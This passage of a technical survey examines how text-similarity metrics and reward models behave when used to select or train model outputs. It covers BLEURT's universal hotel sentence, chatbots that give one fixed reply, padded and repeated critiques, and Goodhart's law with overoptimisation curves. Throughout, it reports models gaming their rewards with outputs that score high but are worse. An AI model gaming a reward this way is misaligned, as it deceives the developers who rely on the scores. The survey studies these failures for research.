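A language model sets the utility by rating each reply from 0 to 4, considering both its teaching quality and how well it fits strategy $\omega$. The rule doesn't compare replies with each other, so one probing question can't outrank another by sharing words with a reply that gives the answer away. For 32 replies and four strategies, it needs 128 evaluations instead of the 1,024 needed to compare all pairs of replies, although each evaluation requires a large language model.

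A more cautious version ignores the probabilities. It first forms a set $\mathcal{C}(x)$ of plausible strategies, chosen so that the right one should be in the set at least 95% of the time. It then selects the reply whose worst rating over this set is highest:

$$y^* = \underset{y}{\arg\max}\ \min_{\omega \in \mathcal{C}(x)} u(y, \omega)$$

The two rules can disagree sharply. In this invented example, the strategies' probabilities are in the column headings:

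| Reply | Focus (0.4) | Probing (0.4) | Telling (0.1) | Generic (0.1) | Expected | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks why the student added the numbers | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.5 |
| Asks the student to talk through the solution | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.55 | 1.0 |

The expected-utility rule selects the specific question. Although the "telling" and "generic" strategies are unlikely, the cautious rule selects the general question because the specific one fits them badly. If the plausible set contained only focusing and probing, the worst ratings would be 2.5 for the specific question and 1.5 for the general one, and both rules would select the specific question.

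The experiments show the same pattern. Daheim and Gurevych drew 32 replies for each conversation in MathDial, a dataset in which human teachers tutor students simulated by a language model. A separate reward model, trained to assess teaching, scored randomly sampled replies 0.858 on average. Selecting by expected utility raised the average to 0.892, and the cautious rule lowered it to 0.809. The classifier picked the teacher's actual strategy only 47% of the time, so the plausible sets contained about three of the four strategies on average. "Telling" and "generic" were in the sets more than half the time, and the researchers attribute the cautious rule's poor choices to these two strategies.

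The other task was writing reviews of scientific papers, where the hidden state is the score that the paper deserves. When Mistral Small 3.2 reviewed conference submissions, the expected-utility rule raised the rating for actionable advice from 1.92 to 2.26, and the cautious rule raised it to 2.13. Drawing more reviews, up to 192 per paper, improved the expected-utility rule's results but worsened the cautious rule's.

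It is less clear that the hidden state produced the gains. The language model also rates general quality, so returning the highest-rated reply without using strategies might have done as well, but the paper doesn't test this. In the reviewing task, the researchers replaced the score classifier, which was right 33% of the time on validation data, with estimates based on the human reviews, which were right 59% of the time. Because these much better estimates of the state didn't significantly change the quality of the selected reviews, the quality rating probably produced most of the gains, at least in reviewing.

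Expected utility doesn't rule out mixed replies either. As in MBR, a reply that half fits two strategies can beat one that fits a single strategy well, if the judge gives the mixture enough credit under both. But a developer can instruct the judge to penalise mixtures, which isn't possible with a similarity metric. The drawback is that the developer has to list the possible forms in advance and find labelled examples to train the classifier.

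### Building the answer in the task's own structure

Some tasks allow a system to remove form from the comparison altogether. The method with which Tomov and colleagues combined sets of oceans also works for other objects, such as labels and graphs. In each case, it computes the object $\ell^*$ with the smallest expected distance $d$ to the sampled ones:

$$\ell^* = \underset{\tilde{\ell} \in \mathcal{L}}{\arg\min}\ \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\big[d(\tilde{\ell}, \ell)\big]$$

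Here $\mathcal{L}$ contains every possible object of that kind. Many structures have a simple formula for the best choice. For a single label, where any wrong answer counts as one error, the best choice is the most common label. For a set, the distance counts wrong and missing items. If a share $q$ of the samples contains an item, including it adds $1-q$ to the average distance and leaving it out adds $q$, so the method keeps items found in at least half of the samples. The same rule works for a summary once a program has turned it into a graph of facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". If the answer is a list of probabilities, the best choice is the average of the sampled lists.

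A bulleted list of two oceans and a sentence naming them become the same set, so layout can't affect the choice. The gains depend on the structure and the model. On questions with several correct answers, combining samples gave 13% fewer errors than the best single sample with Gemma 3 4B, as noted earlier, but only 4% fewer with the much larger Qwen2.5 72B. On questions with one correct answer, combining samples doesn't help because the best object is always among them.

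In translation with Gemma 3 4B, the mean embedding was only slightly closer to the reference than the best sample (cosine distance 0.124 against 0.130). The sampled translation nearest to the mean had a COMET score of 0.848, the same as beam search.

Summaries appear to benefit most, but part of that benefit comes from how the researchers measure errors. They divide the number of wrong and missing facts by the number of facts in the reference, so lower scores are better. With Gemma 3 4B, the combined graph scored 1.60 and the best single sample scored 1.93. An empty summary would score 1, because it misses every fact and gets none wrong, so a system can improve its score by leaving facts out. On F1, which penalises omissions more sensibly, the combined graph beat the best single sample for all four main models, but for each model another decoding method scored higher.

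The combined summary is also a graph rather than ordinary prose. To score it with a metric for factual consistency, Tomov and colleagues turn it back into text by joining its facts with full stops. They recommend their approach for tasks where the underlying object is more useful than its wording, such as extracting data for another program. The approach is little help in writing a reply to a sad friend, where much of the value is in the wording.

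## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score?

Training can lead a model to produce texts that MBR would almost never have the chance to select. If a text has a probability of one in a million, a set of 100 samples contains it for about one prompt in 10,000. But each training update makes the better-scoring candidates a little more probable, and the next candidates come from the updated model. After thousands of updates, a text that was once this rare may be the model's usual answer.

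### The hotel sentence

In an early study of machine translation, *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues first trained small translation models in the ordinary way, to give the reference translations a high probability. They then fine-tuned them by minimum risk training on one of six metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET, UniTE (which is similar to COMET) and BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a text-generating network assigns to it. The experiments covered translation from English into German, Chinese and Finnish, and from each of these into English. The model generated 12 candidate translations per sentence, and the researchers used the same metric for training and for choosing which version of the model to keep.

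Training an English-to-German translation model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% and cut its BLEU score from 28.4 to zero. The model produced the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, regardless of the source. The text praises a hotel's location and staff twice and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". For another 386 sentences, the model produced a version that differs only in one capital letter. BLEURT scores the hotel text at 0.87 when the reference is "123" and 0.90 when it is the single letter "a".

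The other directions show how unevenly this happened. Each row gives the changes when BLEURT was at its highest:

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Updates to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | −349% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | −8% | 1,400 |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% | 100 |
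| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7% | +12% | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% | 250 |

COMET can fall by more than 100% because its scores can be negative. BLEURT rose by less than 2% for translation into English, and COMET rose too, so those gains may be real. In the two directions where BLEURT rose most, the other two scores collapsed. These runs also took the longest to peak, but that may be a result of the collapse and not its cause. Once a model produces a sentence that scores well whatever the input, its score can keep rising as it produces that sentence more often.

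BARTScore did worse than BLEURT. Training on it ruined the translations in five of the six directions, and the German-to-English model often just repeated "Mallorca!" BERTScore caused no collapse, but it never rose by as much as 1%, so training barely optimised it. Training on COMET raised its score without a collapse, but BLEU fell by 3% to 15%. The drop in BLEU could mean freer wording or worse translations, and the researchers had no human ratings to tell which.

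### Two suspected causes

Yan and colleagues blame the training data and the way some metrics compute their scores. The English–German training data contains many hotel reviews with nearly the same wording, such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the translation model can easily produce such sentences. BLEURT learned from related translation data, so it may have learned to give them high scores. The evidence is circumstantial, because the researchers didn't repeat the experiment without the reviews.

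The second cause mainly concerns BARTScore. A metric that rewards probable text will tend to reward repetition, which is easy for a text-generating network to predict. The researchers also tried the reverse calculation, the probability of the reference given the translation. Training on this score then produced universal endings, strings that a model can add to a correct translation without lowering the translation's score.

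The way BERTScore is calculated may have kept it from collapsing. Each token in the candidate needs a good match in the reference, so no single sentence can match every reference well. Nothing in BLEURT's design forces the score to fall when the texts have nothing in common. But the same is true of COMET, which didn't collapse, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

### Keeping the model close to the references

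The simplest remedy is to keep some of the ordinary training. Yan and colleagues combined the two losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}$ is the expected loss under the metric and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the reference, $-\log P(y \mid x)$, added up token by token. The second term grows without limit as the probability of the reference approaches zero. A model that gives the hotel sentence for every source makes the real references extremely improbable, so it pays a heavy penalty.

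The best results for English to German came with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore stayed level and the metrics trained on human ratings rose. Stopping the original training before the collapse gave larger gains on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

The other remedy is to train on two metrics at once. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore kept BLEU nearly level and clearly raised COMET and UniTE. Training on BLEURT and COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%. Training on COMET alone brought similar gains, 13% for COMET and about 10% for UniTE, but lowered BLEU by 15%. However, a pair of metrics helps only if the two don't share the same flaw.

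To check for repeated sentences, the researchers computed the entropy of the outputs,

$$H = -\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of test sentences that received output $i$. With 3,003 sentences, the highest possible value is $\log_2 3003 = 11.55$, when every output is different. The human references reach this value, and so do the models trained on either pair of metrics. The model trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58, the same as if it had used only about 96 different sentences equally often. The measure would miss a universal ending, however, because the outputs could still all be different.

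### Chatbots that give one reply to everything

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, used reinforcement learning to search for similar flaws in dialogue metrics. They trained the chatbot Blenderbot to maximise each of six scores on each of three datasets. They ran each combination ten times and examined the highest-scoring run, so the results are worst cases.

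In 13 of the 18 combinations, the chatbot learned to give one fixed reply to everything. In three it copied parts of the conversation, and in two it filled a fixed template with words from the conversation. These strategies outscored replies written by people in 15 of the 18 combinations. On DailyDialog, a fixed reply ending "What kind of car did you get?" scored 0.985 on the metric MAUDE, while the human replies scored 0.898. On another metric, ATT, a string of exclamation marks and swear words scored 0.435, while the human replies scored 0.0006. On a third metric, copying the conversation, which required no training, scored 0.811, twice as much as the human replies.

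These metrics judge a reply by how well it fits the preceding conversation, without comparing it to a reference. This helps to explain why copying the conversation works. With a reference-based metric, copying would work only if the reference resembled the conversation, and a fixed reply would have to score well against thousands of different references. The hotel sentence shows that this is possible, but Deriu and colleagues' results don't show how often it happens.

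The study also didn't measure response form, but a chatbot with one fixed reply performs the same dialogue act every time. On a dataset of emotional conversations, one such chatbot always replies "I'm so sorry to hear that" and asks what happened, which suits someone who has lost a relative but not someone who has just got engaged.

### Similarity rewards since 2025

Similarity to a reference has returned as a reward for much larger models, usually with GRPO. GRPO reinforces each output according to how its reward $r_i$ compares with the mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of its group:

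$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_r$ magnifies small differences when a metric's scores lie close together. Four answers with BERTScores of 0.850, 0.852, 0.854 and 0.856 get the same values of $A_i$ (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the small differences are mostly noise, that noise affects training as strongly as the larger differences would.

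Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, tested several rewards on two small Qwen models. The tasks were open-ended questions and instructions with reference answers. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers with a grade of at least 4:

| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
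|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 53.2% |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 6.5% | 47.9% |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 8.8% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 65.4% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary training on the references | 14.6% | 14.1% |

Training on BERTScore made both models worse, and the smaller one much worse. The last row suggests that the references were also part of the problem, because ordinary training on them led to low grades too. GPT-4 apparently marked down answers that resembled the references, many of which came from a Reddit forum, so BERTScore may have pulled the models towards poor examples.

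Training with PrefBERT, the researchers' own metric, improved both models using the same references. PrefBERT works much like BLEURT, but it was trained on about 19,000 rated answers instead of rated translations. It can therefore reward general quality as well as closeness to the reference, and the experiment doesn't show how much its scores depend on the reference. GPT-4's grade took organisation into account, but Li and colleagues didn't measure layout or any other aspect of form separately.

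Results from *BLEUBERI* also suggest that the references matter. Its models were trained with BLEU as the reward, scored against high-quality synthetic references. They followed general instructions about as well as models trained with a reward model, and human raters found the two sets of answers similarly helpful. Earlier attempts to train on BLEU had been unstable and produced odd artefacts. *BLEUBERI* attributes the improvement to better references, stronger starting models and better training algorithms.

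A similarity reward can also fail to teach a model anything. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a model reconstructs a text from another model's internal activity. Training it on 18,295 pairs of better and worse reconstructions, chosen by BERTScore, left BERTScore almost unchanged and slightly worsened how well the model conveyed the text's gist and details. When a language model chose the pairs by gist or by detail, the model conveyed both gist and details better, but BERTScore fell.

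Even similar metrics can train a model toward different outputs. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compares five lexical metrics (BLEU, three versions of ROUGE, and METEOR) as rewards for answering spoken questions. Training on each metric gave the best score on that metric, but usually worse scores on the others. The researchers also tried adding the reference to each group of samples, which, like the likelihood loss, trains the model toward the reference. This raised BLEU for speech translation but made question answering worse. They suspect that it works only if the model can already do the task.

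Some developers now choose a scoring model that others have already tested as a reward. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes agents that write peer reviews and replies to reviewers. Part of their reward comes from POLAR, a model built to compare an output with a reference during training. The researchers preferred it to two Qwen models for embedding and ranking texts, which had no record of being tested as rewards.

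### Gains in translation and code repair

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, wanted to improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's Tibetan without harming its Chinese. After brief supervised training, they used GRPO with a reward based on the cosine $s$ between the embeddings of the output and the reference:

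$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is roughly the similarity the model had reached before this stage, so only outputs above that level receive a reward. BLEU for translation between Tibetan and Chinese rose from 0.395 to 0.452, and ROUGE-L for Tibetan headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.253. Neither metric was part of the reward, so it is unlikely that the model merely learned to exploit the embeddings.

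Ordinary supervised training on all the data still produced better translations. They had a BLEU score of 0.601, and GPT-5.2 preferred them in 59.2% of comparisons, against 33.5% for those of the similarity-trained model. For headlines, GPT-5.2 instead preferred the similarity-trained model in 51.2% of comparisons and the supervised model in 35.1%. A news story can have many good headlines, so copying one reference closely may matter less for headlines. Training with the similarity reward also did less damage to other skills. After the translation training, the similarity-trained model averaged 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 41.8 for the supervised model.

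The reward needed a separate rule to check that the output was all in one language. Multilingual embeddings place a sentence and its translation close together, so they do little to discourage a mixture of Tibetan and Chinese. Without the rule, a run that combined embeddings with BLEU ended with a similarity of 0.231 instead of 0.618. The researchers describe mixed-language output as reward hacking, but this run looks more like failed training, because the similarity score itself was low. Language was the only aspect of form they checked. They didn't test, for example, whether the headlines read like headlines.

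Code repair offers a more objective check, because tests can show whether the repaired program works. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs by rewarding patches that resembled a human programmer's. They compared two measures of similarity. The first was lexical. The second was the probability that a language model gave to "yes" when asked whether the model's patch and the human's were similar in meaning, which makes it an LLM judge rather than a similarity metric in the narrower sense.

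| Reward | Bugs fixed, given the right files | Bugs fixed, given four retrieved files |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Lexical similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Lexical similarity, with values under 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Language model's "yes" | 43.0% | 42.3% |

Both rewards helped. The language model's did better by 0.4 points, which is a small difference even when averaged over four runs. Setting low lexical scores to zero helped a little, probably because a small overlap in wording is weak evidence that a patch works. The same cut-off did not clearly help with the language model's score.

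The reward also applied fixed rules to the form of the patch. A patch that a program couldn't parse received −1, and one that left the code unchanged received 0. Such rules are easy to write for code, but they can't determine whether a reply should be an apology or a question.

### Padding, repetition and one safe answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained language models to judge pairs of answers and explain their verdicts. Models often pick the right answer for bad reasons, so the researchers added a reward for explanations that make the same main points as a human critique. An LLM identifies the points and compares them. Models trained with this extra reward judged new examples more accurately than models rewarded only for correct verdicts.

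The first version of the score measured recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to list far too many criticisms, because recall doesn't penalise extra points, and its benchmark results got worse. In a hypothetical case where a person makes four points, a model that makes three of them and nothing else has a recall of 0.75. If it instead lists 20 points that include all four, recall rises to 1, but precision falls from 1 to 0.20 and F1 from 0.86 to 0.33.

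The researchers therefore switched to F1, but with longer training the model began to repeat the same criticism. Its answers became very long, and the reward for explanations rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. Repetition may have worked because the LLM counted every copy as another match. If the model makes one right point and one wrong one, precision is 0.5, but stating the right point nine times raises the measured precision to 0.9. The researchers fixed this by telling the LLM to look for repeated arguments before scoring.

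Before training, recall had looked like an excellent measure. With the strongest LLM and all the human's points, it agreed with the researchers' own labels on 46 of 49 critiques, the best result of any method they tried. Those critiques came from models that weren't rewarded for padding their answers. The researchers give no figures for the padding or the repetition. They checked that outputs followed the required format, but they found both problems by observing the training, not by measuring form.

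Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered much the same problem with emotions in *AffectGPT-RL*. Their model lists the emotions it detects in a video of a person, and in training its lists became long and redundant. The reward, which is not a learned text-similarity metric, groups words by their place on an "emotion wheel", a chart of related emotions, and compares the groups with human labels. Synonyms fall into the same group and don't lower the score, while each additional word is another chance to match a label.

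The researchers then multiplied the reward by a length penalty. One version divides the number of emotion words in the labels by the number in the model's list, so a list twice as long as the labels gets half the reward. All three versions stopped the long lists and lowered the score only slightly, from 68.4 without a penalty to between 67.6 and 68.1 with one. The earlier model without reinforcement learning scored 62.5. The strictest penalty caused the reward to fall during training.

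This study measured emotion as the content of the answer, not as the tone of a reply. Training improved recognition of specific emotions but slightly worsened simple judgements of positive and negative sentiment. Accuracy on one sentiment test fell from 81.3 to 79.4. The researchers partly attribute the decline to the model adding finer emotional terms when "positive" or "negative" would have been enough.

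A model can also settle on one safe kind of answer. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, trained GPT-2 models with a single reward, the cosine similarity between their output and an answer by GPT-4o mini. In one task, the model had to turn a positive sentence into a negative one. The reward quickly jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the variety of its outputs fell almost to zero. The model had probably found a few negative phrases that scored reasonably well for any input.

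The study had no human ratings and no separate check that the sentiment had changed. This is a serious gap because sentences with opposite sentiments can have similar embeddings, so the reward alone can't show whether the model learned the task. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the training left out one of PPO's usual safeguards against large updates.

### Predicting what a person will say next

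Conversation should be the hardest case for similarity rewards because replies vary so much in form. There is still a practical reason to try them, since a model that predicts what people say can stand in for users when developers test or train a chatbot.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next line in DailyDialog. One method was GRPO with 16 candidate replies for each conversation. An untrained copy of the same model rated how close each reply was in meaning to the real one and how much of its information it contained. The two ratings summed to at most 2. In some runs, the model wrote out its reasoning before replying.

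The ratings rose steadily, to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, but the replies got worse. In 100 blind comparisons with human-written lines, the original model won 36.5% of the time, while the models trained on the ratings never won. Their replies were long and overly accommodating, with needless affirmations and irrelevant details. A longer reply can include more of the information in the reference, so a rating for completeness encourages this padding.

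Ordinary likelihood training on the same conversations raised the win rate to 47.3%. The best method combined likelihood with reasoning. If $z$ is the reasoning and $y$ the real reply to conversation $x$, then

$$\log p(y \mid x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Training raises the right-hand side, so the model learns to favour reasoning that makes the real reply more probable. Training uses no judge, and the model gains nothing by writing a longer reply. The model won 49.8% of the comparisons, so the two human annotators showed almost no preference between its lines and real ones.

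The average log probability of the real replies followed the same pattern. It was −3.6 for the original model, −1.7 after ordinary training and −1.2 with the combined method. Training on the ratings lowered it to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with reasoning. Together with the human comparisons, these low values show that the model had moved away from how people talk. Low values alone wouldn't prove that its replies were bad, since a model could put most of its probability on one good reply and leave little for the real one.

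GRPO includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but here its weight $\beta$ was only 0.001, which does little to keep the model away from strange replies. In the standard theory, training with such a penalty ideally multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.001, a reward higher by 0.01 increases a reply's probability relative to another's by a factor of about 22,000.

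Gandhi and colleagues had also tried to reward matching intentions and style, but dropped both because the model's ratings agreed poorly with people's. They report no measure of dialogue act or emotion, although DailyDialog labels every line for both, so it is unclear how many of the failures were failures of form. One of their examples shows why this is hard to judge. Someone's cat has run away, and the real reply expresses hope and asks whether the person will get another pet. The best model produces a friendly reply that expresses sympathy and mentions its own cat, but leaves out the question. The model with ordinary training produces a question that the person has already answered.

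Likelihood training worked far better here than it did for Li and colleagues, who got poor answers from it. The goals differ in that a simulated user should sound like the people in the data, including their usual mix of questions, jokes and short replies, whereas an assistant should give a good answer even if the reference is a careless Reddit post.

Other work on simulated users adds signals for what the person wants. *LLM-Driven Preference Data Synthesis for Proactive Prediction of the Next User Utterance* (2026) evaluates predictions with embedding similarity and with a language model that checks whether the intent matches. The researchers argue that embedding similarity gives too much weight to pronouns, discourse markers and other surface details, and too little to the user's main intent. But some of these details distinguish one kind of utterance from another, as when "Could you" begins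 a request and "I could" begins an offer.

*TRACER* (2026) bases its reward on a whole conversation. At each turn, the simulated user produces a short rationale, a score for its current intent and a reply. The reward compares the sequence of scores and replies with those of a real user, using an alignment method that allows one conversation to move faster than the other. A simulated user whose replies stay on topic can still lose reward if its interest rises or fades at the wrong point. The intent scores, though not dialogue acts, provide information about the user's attitude that similarity between replies could miss.

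## Why does a metric that agreed with people stop agreeing once it is optimised?

A metric's correlation with human ratings is measured on a particular set of texts. Optimisation replaces those texts with others that score unusually high, and some of these score high only because the metric overrates them. For instance, the recall score for critiques agreed closely with the researchers' own labels until a model trained on it learned to pad its answers.

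### What agreement with people establishes

Nobody can measure the quality of a text directly, and the same is true of anxiety and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such an attribute a construct and ask for evidence of construct validity whenever no single outside criterion fully captures it.

In their example, a test has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety must also rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Their case would be stronger if scores rose with ratings of tenseness, were higher in patients with anxiety, and were unrelated to career aims.

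A metric's correlation with human ratings shows only that the metric predicts the ratings of one collection of texts. The correlation may come from quality, but it may also come from length or topic if the better texts in that collection were longer or more on topic.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. A metric validated for ranking translation systems therefore still needs to be validated for training them. Messick names two threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores also depend on something else, as when some pupils do well on a reading test because they already know the passage.

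Similarity metrics respond weakly to form, which is part of what makes a reply good. This is construct underrepresentation, meaning that the metrics miss part of what they are supposed to measure. BLEURT's high scores for the hotel sentence are construct-irrelevant variance, because they reflect something other than quality.

Correlations don't reveal this underrepresentation when the validation texts hardly vary in form, as in translation. Optimising a metric that ignores form also doesn't push a system towards the wrong form unless that form happens to score higher, as the mixed answer did in the router example.

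### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people rely on them to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, and text generation has examples of each.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the metric. The highest-scoring text is usually both good and scored too high by chance. If a system picks the highest-scoring of 100 summaries, that summary is probably worse than its score suggests, even if the metric is right on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone.

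In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches texts so unlike the usual ones that the metric no longer tracks human judgement as it did before. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used COMETKiwi to choose among English-to-Icelandic translations by Qwen2.5 models. For a sentence about prison oversight, the highest-scoring of 4 samples was in poor Icelandic and scored 0.31. The highest-scoring of 256 was partly in Chinese and scored 0.41, and the highest-scoring of 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80. The human ratings used to train COMETKiwi probably included few translations into the wrong language.

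Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Good legal answers often cite authorities, but adding citations to a wrong answer doesn't correct it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO on an imperfect reward. After training, its answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average, while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points.

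Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, perhaps untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Similarly, the organisers of a translation competition that ranks entries by COMET want good translations, but an entrant who wants to win can train a system to score well on COMET.

### The best of 100 samples

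The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that a text's score $M$ is its quality $Q$ plus an independent error $E$, that both follow normal distributions, and that both average zero. Then the expected quality of a text with score $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid M = m] = m\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If these are equal, quality accounts for half of the score.

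With $\sigma_Q$ as the unit, the standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring sample therefore has an average score of $2.51 \times 1.41 = 3.55$ and an average quality of 1.77:

| Samples | Score of the selected text | Its quality | Quality if people could pick the best |
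|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The score is twice the quality, but choosing by the metric still achieves 71% of the possible gain. In this model, more samples always improve quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that error of this kind can't explain why quality sometimes falls.

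Independent error can lower quality if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies errors that follow a power law, which makes extreme values much more common than under a normal distribution. If the error has a thicker tail than quality does, the correlation between score and quality becomes negative among the top scores.

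A small change to the calculation has a similar effect. Suppose 1% of texts contain an oddity that adds 10 to the score but is unrelated to quality. The selected text's average quality is 0.99 with 10 samples but only 0.77 with 100, because 63% of sets of 100 contain at least one such text. With 1,000 samples it recovers to 1.06, because a set that large usually contains several odd texts and the system picks the highest-scoring one.

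### Adding a form that the metric cannot see

Suppose the errors are normal again, and 10% of samples have the wrong form, such as a question where the user needed an answer. If form is unrelated to the score, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 samples improves the content by 1.77, but the chosen sample still has the wrong form 10% of the time.

If the wrong form adds one unit to the score, the highest-scoring of 100 samples has the wrong form about 36% of the time, and this share grows with more samples. The metric can still look successful, because the selected texts have better content on average than random ones. If the wrong form instead lowers the score by one unit, the share drops to about 2%.

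The method determines which case applies. When a metric compares candidates with a human reference, a change of form usually lowers the score a little, so optimisation should reduce the number of wrong forms. With MBR, a mixed answer can instead score highest, and training can make a high-scoring form more common in the samples.

### Measured curves

Tracking true quality throughout optimisation would take a great many human ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller models, and used the large model's score as the measure of true quality.

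They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. Picking the best of $n$ samples gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for 100 samples. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, true quality followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

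where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. Quality first rises and then falls, and for the best of $n$ it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on the divergence had much the same effect as stopping early.

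More recent studies find the same decline on tasks where true quality is easier to check. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports that choosing the highest-scoring of many answers lowers accuracy on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, three tests with known correct answers. This decline can also come early. In the first tenth of the legal model's training, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%.

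But the curve doesn't have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a metric that rates every text too high by the same amount. Such a metric still ranks texts perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four possible shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

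Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded measure of quality, but this is too general. In the example with the odd texts, quality rises, falls and rises again, and capping its extreme values to make it bounded would barely change the numbers. The theorem does hold if average quality itself turns at most once as the score increases. Without that assumption, a developer who sees quality fall can't be sure that it will keep falling, or that it won't fall again after recovering.

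Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how the peak depends on training data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and the researchers trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They prove an upper limit on the average gain in quality:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

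Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ the divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. While $K$ is the smaller term, more optimisation can improve quality. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to identify better answers.

In the experiments, the peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so each doubling of the data added less than the one before. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Because $K$ is close to $\log n$ for large $n$, the result also suggests that the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

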